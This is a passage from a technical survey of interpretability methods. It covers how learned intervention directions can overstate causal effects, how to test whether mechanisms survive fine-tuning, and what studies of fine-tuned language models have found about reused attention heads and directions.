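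With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With squared error, the median deviation from T was 3.0%. Since only the loss differed, this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess.

The geometry also fits the theory. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the readout direction and the average input change was about 80 degrees. In the 13 models that don't cap their logits, the angle measured on the training pairs predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model.

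Scoring interventions by accuracy can hide the excess effect of a learned direction. In 317 of the 1,103 cases, the learned direction moved the logits further than whole-state patching did, but both produced the right answer on every test pair.

Inside the network, the reference at each place (one part of the sentence at one layer) is the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 places in the six smallest models. At 16,489 of them, the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state. At 4,300 places it moved the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

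Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In one film review, patching the verb's whole state at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output by 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. When the researchers kept the attention weights at their unpatched values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 0.09 T. A learned direction can include components that make later attention heads attend more to the verb, even if those components don't differ between the two inputs.

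Training with squared error removes most of the excess inside the network only if the target is right. Interventions trained to match the total effect T still had effects a median of 0.09 T above the whole-state effect, compared with 0.11 T for cross-entropy. Interventions trained to match the whole-state effect at the same location had effects close to it.

The excess also changes how to interpret a published ranking. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how far their interventions shift the log-odds between two answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by the benchmark's score for whole-state patching. The median ratio for DAS ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 across nine model sizes, and no other method consistently exceeded 1.

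They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the two inputs, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected this in five smaller models, the difference of means scored nearly as high as whole-state patching on those tasks, and DAS still scored higher than both. In their own reconstruction of the benchmark, almost all of the gap between DAS and whole-state patching arose because DAS scored higher at the places it chose than whole-state patching did at those same places, rather than because DAS had found better places.

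### Why held-out inputs do not remove the excess

A direction's effect on pair i has a part that all pairs share and a part specific to that pair:

eᵢ(u) = s(u) + rᵢ(u).

For new pairs from the same distribution, rᵢ averages zero. Held-out testing therefore removes any gain from fitting quirks of the training pairs, but it leaves s(u) unchanged, and most of the excess is in s(u). In the toy network, u has an effect of 8.32 on every pair that differs by 4 in the first entry, whether or not that pair was in the training set.

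Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed this with new sentence templates for a task with two names, where the learned direction exceeded T in all 13 models tested. On a set of factual questions with held-out prompts, the learned direction exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it.

Larger changes to the test sentences often removed the excess, but they also reduced the learned direction's effect. On grammatical constructions unlike those used for training, its median effect was only 0.45 T. Testing on very different inputs therefore doesn't isolate the network's own effect.

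### False survival and false loss

An excess matters more for survival when it inflates the effect by different amounts in the two checkpoints. This can happen because fine-tuning can change the excess separately from the effect that the network itself produces. Suppose we learn u in the toy network with readout (1, 3, 0) and then fine-tune the network in one of two ways, both of which change only the readout and leave the activations the same.

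| Checkpoint | Whole state | e1 | Learned direction u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, readout (1, 3, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8.32 |
| Fine-tuned, readout (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2.63 |
| Fine-tuned, readout (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5.69 |

With the readout (1, 0, 0), the property affects the output exactly as before, but u has an absolute retention of only 0.32. With the readout (0, 3, 0), the property no longer affects the output, but u has an absolute retention of 0.68. Share retention doesn't correct the false loss in the first case, because the whole-state effect is 4 before and after fine-tuning. It does let us detect the false survival in the second case, because its denominator is 0 in the fine-tuned model.

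Training a new direction on each checkpoint doesn't solve this problem either. The best new direction has an effect of 4 with the first fine-tuned readout and 6 with the second, so the effect is again larger in the model that has stopped using the property.

This could happen with Konrad and colleagues' pretrained model. Moral framing did not affect its verdicts, and the model represented the framing almost at right angles to the readout direction for its verdict. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that whole-state patching of the final state would do almost nothing here, while the first-order formula still allows a learned direction to have an effect. DAS might therefore make the pretrained model appear to use the framing already, and so hide much of what instruction tuning changed.

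Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess varies between related models. The effect of cross-entropy DAS relative to T grew by a median of 16 to 29% per task from the smallest to the largest of three models in each of three families. They tested only base models, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning changes the excess.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

The readout (0, 3, 0) produces what Makelov, Lange and Nanda call an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their illusory direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs. In the toy network, e1 is the disconnected part and e2 is the dormant part. Patching along their combination uses the difference along e1 to change the activation along e2.

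They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues it with "Mary". To make the model prefer the wrong name, they patched between sentences with the first two names in opposite orders. They used DAS to find a direction inside the layer-8 MLP, a component that processes each token's vector separately. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching all the MLP's hidden activations increased it by 8%.

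The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything downstream. After Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in this null space, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They conclude that the intervention had created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing prevents natural activations from having a component in the null space, so even a direction the network really uses can lose much of its effect when we remove its null-space part.

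Wu and colleagues use Makelov and colleagues' toy network as an example. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the readout is (0, 2, 1). The third entry, in direction e3, carries the signal. Patching e3 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. According to Wu and colleagues, patching only the part of e3 outside the null space gives 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that everyone considers correct.

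This calculation leaves the remaining part of e3 shorter than unit length. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching the line that this part spans, which gives 5. But the illusory direction passes the test too, because for every direction the part outside the null space lies along (0, 2, 1), so the example doesn't support either side. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinction artificial in this small network, because rotating its hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

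Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't generalise. They would regard these effects as evidence of latent causal structure if better experiments confirmed them.

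Testing for survival doesn't require deciding whether "illusion" is the right word. Whole-state patching shows that GPT-2 Small doesn't promote the other name through this MLP on these inputs. Finding the same direction in two checkpoints would show that both can respond to it, but not that either uses it.

However, an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported as faithful to the model's computation. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

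### Nonlinear alignment maps

Replacing the rotation in DAS with a more flexible function creates another problem. According to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align any algorithm with a network.

Suppose every input produces a different activation. An unrestricted map could identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables and store them in separate coordinates. After an intervention on those coordinates, the inverse map could return an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The intervention would succeed every time because the map runs the algorithm, even if the network does not.

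Such a map could fit the base model's algorithm to a fine-tuned model that no longer used it, and retention would be close to 1. Restricting the map to a rotation prevents this, but a single learned direction can still make retention too high.

A randomly initialised network of the same architecture is a useful control, because any effect found there can't come from something the network has learned. CausalGym reported that DAS found causal effects even in randomly initialised networks.

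### Interventions outside the natural distribution

Patching combines parts of two activations, and the result may be unlike any activation the network produces on its own. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case where natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and outside the disc. With enough patches, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

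They also measured the problem in trained models, using difference-of-means patching, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS. For each method, they calculated how far the changed activations would have to move to match the distribution of natural ones. This distance was larger than the distance between samples of natural activations.

An intervention that moves activations outside their natural distribution can be harmless if the deviation doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if the deviation activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour the test doesn't measure. Checking the length of the activation may not reveal this. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching a direction never adds a longer vector than patching the whole state.

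The frozen base subspace may be particularly vulnerable, because we fit it to the base model's activations but use it to combine activations from the fine-tuned model. Its patches could be realistic in one checkpoint but not the other. Their effect might then shrink because later layers process unfamiliar activations poorly, or persist because those activations trigger another pathway.

Grant and colleagues add a Counterfactual Latent loss to training to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations without lowering accuracy. A modified version, which constrains only the causally relevant dimensions, improved interventions on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues call this an initial step. The loss also acts while we fit the subspace,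 so in a survival test it can't ensure that the frozen subspace produces natural activations in another checkpoint.

### Which safeguards address which errors

| Error | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The loss selects an effect larger than the network's own | Patch the whole state at the same place in both checkpoints |
| The direction has components along which the inputs don't differ | Search only within the span of the observed input differences |
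| The direction fits peculiarities of the training pairs | Test on held-out pairs |
| The patch works by changing attention | Repeat it with attention weights fixed at their unpatched values |
| A flexible map performs the computation | Use a rotation, and repeat the fit on a randomly initialised network |
| Patched activations are unlike natural ones | Measure their distance from natural activations in both checkpoints |

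Whole-state patching provides a reference for one place, but it measures normal behaviour imperfectly. At two layers of Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole states of only the adjective and verb in a film review, and the output moved by 120 to 122% of the total effect. Mixing states from two inputs can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the entire input, even without any learned directions.

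Training with a squared error that targets the whole-state effect corrects the size of the base effect, but it may still choose a misleading direction. With the readout (1, 3, 0), e1 and the readout direction, (0.32, 0.95, 0), each have an effect of 4. After the readout changes to (1, 0, 0), e1 still has an effect of 4, but the old readout direction has an effect of only 0.4. If the readout instead changes to (0, 3, 0), e1 has no effect, but the old readout direction has an effect of 3.6. Both directions have the correct effect size in the base model, but only e1 correctly measures survival.

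Searching only within the span of the input differences avoids this in the toy network, because e1 is then the only option. When the differences span several dimensions, some excess can remain. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate this excess for a model with 2,048 dimensions and an eight-dimensional search space containing the true direction of change and seven random ones. At an angle of 80 degrees, the largest possible effect falls from 3.38 times the whole-state effect to about 1.03 times.

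## Telling redistribution from rotation and loss

If the frozen base subspace has less effect in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, and the safeguards against inflated effects give no reason to distrust this result, four more measurements help explain the drop. Three come from patching the matched subspace, the complement (everything outside the frozen subspace) and the whole state. The fourth is the score, on held-out inputs, of a new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model's activations.

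| Outcome | Frozen subspace | Matched subspace | Complement | Held-out probe | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in place | Full effect | Full effect | No effect | Accurate | Full effect |
| Rotated | Reduced | Full effect | The rest | Accurate | Full effect |
| Redistributed | Reduced | Part of the effect | The rest | Accurate | Full effect |
| Present but unread | No effect | No effect | No effect | Accurate | No effect |
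| Lost | No effect | No effect | No effect | At chance | No effect |

"Full effect" means an effect about as large as the base model's whole-state effect, after allowing for any overall rescaling of the outputs. Results often fall between the rows, because a subspace can rotate a little and lose some of its effect.

Only the probe separates the last two rows. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) draws a similar distinction for single features, whose vectors can rotate or change length during training. A feature loses capacity if it fades or comes to overlap with other features, and later layers can't undo the overlap. If the feature keeps its capacity but moves, and the next layer's readout doesn't adjust, the information is still there but the next layer receives the wrong signal.

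The same training run can produce both outcomes at different times. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) argues that outputs adapt quickly to a narrower range of training data, while representations degrade slowly as noise from the updates accumulates. A checkpoint saved between these stages would still contain information that its outputs no longer use, and a later one might have lost it. The paper suggests this explains why other prompts can often restore an ability that fine-tuning seemed to remove. Its analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning on a subset of the original kind of data.

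Before we call a property unread or lost, we should also patch neighbouring layers and tokens. Huang and Hahn chose patching sites in GPT-2 Small that came after all the heads that gather the information and before all the heads that use it. At one token, patching a single layer later would have affected only one of the heads that use the information, because the others had already copied it. If fine-tuning makes the model read a property earlier, whole-state patching at the old layer will make the property look lost even though the model still uses it.

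Opposing effects can also cancel. Suppose two inputs to the toy network differ by (4, 4, 0) and the readout is (1, −1, 0). Patching the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching e1 raises it by 4 and patching e2 lowers it by 4. This doesn't fit the "present but unread" row, because patching either the frozen subspace or its complement alone changes the output.

### Spread depends on the partition

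Rotation and redistribution differ in only one column of the table, and that column depends on how we chose the matched subspace. In the toy network's base model, every input pair differs by 4 along e1, and the output changes by 4. Consider two ways in which fine-tuning could change this:

- **Rotation.** The activations and readout turn by 45 degrees, so every pair differs by (2.83, 2.83, 0) and the readout is (0.71, 0.71, 0).
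- **Split.** Half the pairs still differ by 4 along e1, the other half now differ by 4 along e2, and the readout is (1, 1, 0).

| Patched | Effect after rotation | Effect after split |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 2 on every pair | 4 on half the pairs, 0 on the others |
| e2 | 2 on every pair | 0 on half the pairs, 4 on the others |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 4 on every pair | 4 on every pair |
| Whole state | 4 on every pair | 4 on every pair |

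The average effects are the same in both cases. Each axis has an average effect share of 0.5, and the diagonal direction has the full effect. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the average effect of a subspace U is, to first order, tr(UᵀMU), where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ, w is the gradient of the output and Δ is the difference between the two activations. Both changes give the same M, with rows (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so no subspace's average effect can distinguish them.

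M has eigenvalues 4, 0 and 0, so its trace is 4. The effects along any three perpendicular axes add up to the trace, but the choice of axes determines whether that total is concentrated in one axis or spread across several. The original axes have effects of 2, 2 and 0. If the diagonal is one of the axes, the effects are 4, 0 and 0. If all three axes are at equal angles to the diagonal, each has an effect of 4/3.

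A direction trained on the output will therefore not reveal the split. Distributed alignment search would find the diagonal, which works on every pair. The earlier safeguards would not detect the problem, because the diagonal lies within the span of the input differences, and its effect equals the whole-state effect and holds on new pairs. We would wrongly conclude that the subspace had rotated by 45 degrees.

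Effects on individual pairs distinguish the rotation from the split, as does the share of the activation change that a direction captures. The diagonal captures all of each pair's change after the rotation, but only half of its squared length after the split, because the changes then run along two different axes.

To measure redistribution, we need to fix a partition of the activation space before the test. We can learn it from the base model's activations on the analysis training set, for example with neighbor distance minimization (NDM), and then apply the same rotation and block sizes to both checkpoints. If the coordinates have drifted, we need to carry the partition through the alignment map. After the 45-degree rotation, the unmapped axes have effects of 2, 2 and 0, which looks like redistribution, but the mapped axes have effects of 4, 0 and 0. After the split, the map is close to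 the identity if the rest of the activation space stayed where it was, so the effects remain 2, 2 and 0.

### Measuring concentration

With a fixed partition into S subspaces, the Gini coefficient summarises how unequally they share the effect. Huang and Hahn borrow this measure from studies of inequality. If subspace a has effect E_a, it is

G = Σ_a Σ_b |E_a − E_b| / (2S Σ_a E_a).

G is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and 1 − 1/S if one subspace has the entire effect. For the toy network's three axes, effects of 4, 0 and 0 give the maximum of 0.67, and effects of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.33. Because the maximum depends on S, Gini coefficients are comparable only between partitions with similar numbers of subspaces. The formula also assumes no effect is negative. Effects of 6, −2 and 0 give 1.33, which is above the maximum, so negative effects are better listed separately.

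Huang and Hahn used the Gini coefficient to test whether NDM's subspaces correspond to variables in two known circuits of GPT-2 Small. In one test, the model continued sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where valid continuations are above 32. They patched each subspace with its activation from a sentence about 1701 and measured how much the total probability of valid years fell. Of the 13 subspaces at layer 9, one with 64 dimensions lowered this probability by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5.4 points, and no other exceeded 2. The coefficient was 0.72.

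After looking at several such distributions, Huang and Hahn treated values of G above 0.6 as satisfactory. Around 0.5, several subspaces shared the effect, and below 0.3 there was no clear concentration. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and for fine-tuning, the change in G between checkpoints is more informative than its level. If G falls by more than it does when we refit the partition on the base model, and whole-state patching still has its full effect, the effect has spread over more subspaces.

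### Correcting for size and variance

Large subspaces tend to have large effects because they contain more of the activation. When Huang and Hahn cut GPT-2's original coordinates into blocks without rotating them, patching a 128-dimensional block changed the logit difference by almost 0.4 in one test, and patching a 32-dimensional block changed it by less than 0.1. The Gini coefficient of the effects was 0.33. Dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions lowered the coefficient to 0.05, so nearly all the apparent concentration came from the block sizes.

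This correction creates another problem because principal components can concentrate most of the variance in a few dimensions, which then have a large effect per dimension for every property. Huang and Hahn therefore also divide each effect by the subspace's total variance. The table gives the average over their five tests, all with the same block sizes.

| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Average |
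|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components, largest in the smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The autoencoder clusters score almost the same as NDM on raw effects, and NDM's advantage appears only after the corrections. Some of the individual results behind the averages are also weak. In a test on the position of a name, NDM scored 0.63 on raw effects but only 0.38 per unit of variance.

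Huang and Hahn picked NDM's settings using the same tests, which favours it somewhat. But the average was between 0.52 and 0.71 for all 24 combinations of settings they tried, so even the worst settings scored far above the random rotation, though below the autoencoder clusters.

A fixed partition has the same block sizes in both checkpoints, so block size alone can't make the effect look more spread out after fine-tuning. But variance can change, so we should divide by the base model's variance in both checkpoints. Otherwise, G could change even if all the effects stayed the same.

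Concentration also doesn't show that a subspace is specific to one property, so we need to patch it with a different edit too. Huang and Hahn falsely told Qwen2.5-1.5B that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for his field. They patched a 256-dimensional subspace with activations from a prompt with an invented name throughout, which removes the model's own knowledge of the person. The model then always answered "Literature". When they patched the same subspace from a prompt with an invented name only at the first mention, which breaks the link to the false statement, the rate of correct answers didn't change.

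### The smallest dimension with most of the effect

Another way to measure concentration is to put directions in a fixed order, patch the first k of them and find the smallest k that reaches 50% (k50) or 80% (k80) of the whole-state effect. After the split in the toy network, patching e1 and then e2 gives a k50 of 1 and a k80 of 2. If we start with the diagonal, both are 1.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured both on TabPFN 2.5, a network that predicts one column of a table from example rows. They ran it on examples from one dataset and patched in activations from a run on another. At block 12 of 24, they patched the leading principal components of the 192-dimensional activations, ordered by variance without using labels.

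Replacing every activation at this block moved the predictions only 58 to 94% of the way to those of the other run, because the network rescales its output using the original examples. Sharma and colleagues therefore divided each patch's effect by this whole-state effect. Across eight pairs of real datasets, k50 was between 24 and 64, and k80 was between 32 and 96. Patching 64 directions produced 85 to 95% of the whole-state effect in seven pairs and 59% in the eighth. Random sets of 64 directions produced 6 to 35%.

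Testing only one number of directions can be misleading. With 32 directions, the transfer produced 86% of the effect for a pair of small time-series datasets but only 18% for a pair of gas-sensor datasets. With 64 directions, it produced 95% and 87%. The gap between k50 and k80 can also be large. In a smaller network that Sharma and colleagues trained on synthetic signals, two directions produced 59% of a full transfer and 16 produced 69%, but 32 produced 98%.

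A low k50 doesn't show which property the directions represent. In a control, Sharma and colleagues shuffled the target values in the second dataset to remove any relation to the other columns. The effect was just as concentrated, with a k50 of 16. The leading directions therefore seem to carry the influence of the examples in general.

The order of the directions also affects k80. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth direction from a language model changed its answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 autoencoder features most aligned with that direction changed 6.8%, and removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and influence on the output changed 12.1%. To compare checkpoints, we need to choose the order in the base model and keep it. Reordering by effect in the fine-tuned model may hide a real increase in k80.

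### Second copies

The measures so far divide up effects that add together, but the effects of two copies of the same information may not add. In the earlier example, two inputs had activations (1, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 0), and the output was either the larger or the smaller of the first two entries. The table adds two simpler outputs and two broader ablations. Before ablation, each output differs by 4 between the two inputs, and each number in the table is how much of that difference an ablation removes.

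| Output | Ablate e1 | Ablate e2 | Ablate both | Ablate all except e1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two entries | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Larger entry | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Smaller entry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If fine-tuning has created a second copy, as in the "larger entry" row, ablating both copies together shows that the network still depends on the pair. The joint damage minus the sum of the single damages is a useful summary. It is 0 for both the first entry and the average, 4 for the larger entry and −4 for the smaller one.

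Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the last three arrangements ADDER, OR and AND gates. They compare two ways to search for the parts of a network that matter. Noising starts from a normal run and inserts activations from an altered input, while denoising starts from a run on the altered input and restores the normal activations. They prove that noising can't find all the inputs to an OR gate and denoising can't find all the inputs to an AND gate, so a complete search needs both. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined different functions that were all necessary.

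Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 13 subspaces have 8,191 non-empty combinations. A faster method is to ablate the frozen subspace, keep it ablated, and ablate each of the other 12 in turn. This finds the second copy if there are only two, but it fails if there are three, because removing any two still leaves one. To check for missed copies, we can ablate all the identified subspaces at once. If changing the property still changes the output, we have missed at least one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* similarly counts a circuit as complete only if removing it badly damages performance.

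Ablating nearly the whole activation in a real model removes much more than the property under study, so the "all except e1" test works better as an interchange. We replace the complement with its value from an input that differs only in that property. If the output doesn't change, the frozen subspace is enough to preserve the original answer.

A probe on the dimensions outside a subspace can show whether information was copied into the subspace or moved there. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) trained a language model to represent chosen features in 16 reserved dimensions out of 3,072. The researchers fitted probes to the other 3,056. If the information had only been copied, these probes should have been about as accurate as probes on the full activations before training. Their accuracy was lower, which suggests that the information had partly moved, although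 some of it remained outside the reserved dimensions. For a feature with no reserved dimension, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, so neither the training nor the missing 16 dimensions explains the larger falls.

### Compensation by later components

Ablation can also have little effect because later parts of the network compensate for it. In GPT-2 Small, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) removed all the attention heads it had identified as copying the correct name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation after removing whole attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found it on general text after removing single heads, though the amount varied from head to head.

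Some of this compensation comes from components that normally oppose the prediction. *Copy Suppression* (2023) divides the change in each later component's direct effect by the total change over all later components. By this measure, two heads in GPT-2 Small that suppress names the model is about to predict accounted for 39% of the compensation. They had less to suppress, so they pushed the correct name down less.

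A toy version shows why this can look like repair. Suppose e1 adds twice the first entry to the output, and a later component subtracts the first entry once. Changing the first entry by 4 then changes the output by 8 − 4 = 4. Ablating e1 removes its direct contribution of 8, but the output difference shrinks by only 4 because the subtraction disappears too. Half the damage seems to have been repaired even though no backup has switched on.

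Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this explanation on four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to different levels λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite kind of statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each level, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the verdict and fitted

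E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then jump, whereas a component that always opposes the core neurons would follow a straight line with a negative slope γ_r. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three levels predicted two intermediate levels well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch for these components, but it can't rule out other smooth curves. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components by the truth-related words they promote or suppress, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

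In the models with two core neurons, small changes to both at once affected the later components more than the combined effects of changing each neuron separately. When the researchers changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal. Single ablations would therefore underestimate how much the later components depend on the pair.

Removing components cumulatively can separate different kinds of compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The net response of the backup heads grew, while the suppression from opposing heads fell almost to zero by the tenth removal, leaving almost none to release as further compensation. Blocking only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response. A fixed response to that direct signal therefore can't explain all of the compensation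 in this model, although the signal could also reach the backup heads indirectly.

Base models can already contain such compensation, so we need to run the same single, joint and cumulative ablations in both checkpoints. Fine-tuning may also change the strength of the compensation. Suppose the later component in the toy example starts subtracting 1.5 times the first entry instead of once. Patching e1 then changes the output by 2 instead of 4, even though e1 carries the same information and makes the same direct contribution. The whole-state effect also falls to 2 and the complement still has no effect, so absolute retention is 0.5 but share retention is 1. Redistribution would instead leave the whole-state effect at 4 and give the complement an effect of 2.

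## What studies of fine-tuned language models have found

No published study seems to run the whole sequence, so the evidence comes from studies that each run part of it, and their conclusions appear to conflict. Some report that fine-tuning reuses what the model already had, while others report that it changes the mechanism substantially or that there is no clean subspace to follow.

### A direction estimated before training

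The closest to the full sequence is *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026), which estimates a direction before training and then tests it in the trained models. Gupta and Gupta studied what a model does when a text in the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trained nine versions of it:

- Three used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. One of these trained mostly on texts that contradict known facts.
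- One used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one.
- Five used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The study repeated the main comparisons on larger Qwen models and on models from the Llama and Phi families. All the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the results don't show what happens when a pretrained model first becomes an assistant.

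Gupta and Gupta paired each of 1,089 facts that the starting model knew with a text that stated a false alternative, then measured how often each version of the model chose the text's answer over the true one. The starting model followed the text 55.8% of the time. SFT on contradicting texts raised this to 62.0%, and DPO raised it to 64.6%. On the kind of questions used in DPO training, the rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. No GRPO version gained more than 3.6 points, and the two that Gupta and Gupta retrained with four seeds showed no reliable gain.

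They then disabled each of the model's 336 attention heads, one at a time, in each version. In all six versions they tested, at least seven of the starting model's eight most important heads were still in the top eight. All eight were in the GRPO versions, as expected, because those versions' behaviour had barely changed. The SFT and DPO versions kept seven of the eight, which is more informative.

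The high head overlap is unlikely to arise simply because a few heads matter for every task, since a matched control task that required recalling facts from memory shared none of its top eight heads with the conflict task. Removing the conflict heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the conflict task and by only 0.35 on the recall task. The separation was weaker in the other direction, where removing the recall heads lowered the logit difference by 6.79 on the recall task and by 1.90 on the conflict task.

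Gupta and Gupta estimated the direction by averaging the starting model's layer-21 activations over items where it followed the text and subtracting the average over items where it followed its memory. When they re-estimated the direction in four trained versions, its cosine with the original was 0.92 to 0.98. The direction also changed little as DPO changed the model's behaviour. DPO made more than 90% of its eventual gain in the first 160 of 800 steps, but the cosine with the starting direction never fell below 0.968.

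The causal test added the original direction to the starting model's activations and subtracted it from the trained models' activations. Each result was compared with the result of using a random direction of the same length. The table shows the share of items on which the model gave only the text's answer.

| Model and intervention | Original direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, added | 0.57 | 0.46 |
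| SFT on contradicting texts, subtracted | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| DPO, subtracted | 0.43 | 0.70 |

This is good evidence that the original direction still controls the behaviour after training, but weaker evidence for the study's main claim that the gains from training depend on it. The subtraction pushed both trained models below the level of the starting model, so it removed more than the gains. Subtracting a direction that strongly affects the behaviour in every version of the model would do this even if training had improved the behaviour in some other way. Subtracting the same amount from the starting model would show whether the direction's effect grew, shrank or stayed the same during training.

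The subtracted vector was also large, about half as long as a typical Qwen activation. Subtracting it raised the share of the DPO model's answers that didn't clearly choose either source from 27% to 41%, so only about half of the fall can be a switch to the memorised answer. Adding the direction to the starting model at a lower strength, which passed the study's checks for side effects, recovered 35% of DPO's gain, a more cautious estimate of how much this one direction explains.

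The effect also depended on the layer. In the DPO-trained Llama model, subtracting the original direction at layer 15 lowered the share by 20 points, but subtracting it at layer 21 had no reliable effect. Researchers who tested only layer 21 would have concluded that the direction had lost its influence.

### The same attention heads in entity tracking

The idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms goes back to work such as that of Prakash and colleagues in 2024. They first worked out how the base model, Llama-7B, tracks which object is in which of seven boxes, and finally pasted activations from fine-tuned models into it.

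The researchers found 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group collects information about each box's part of the text, the second detects the position of the right object, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object. Patching supports the claim that the heads carry the object's position rather than its name. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the position heads with those from a text where the answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in the original text.

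They then applied this circuit unchanged to three fine-tuned models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of base circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

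The base model's circuit reproduces 88 to 97% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that the models mainly use the same circuit. Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01.

Less than half of the accuracy gained from arithmetic training appears when only the original heads are active. Training raised accuracy by 0.16, but the base circuit's accuracy rose by only 0.07 in Goat and 0.06 in FLoat. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat directly, they found circuits of 175 heads in each, including most of the original ones. The difference in size between these circuits and the original is hard to interpret because the search method has no natural cut-off for how many heads to include. Still, both results suggest that fine-tuning kept the old heads in the circuit and added new ones, which according to the study do the same jobs.

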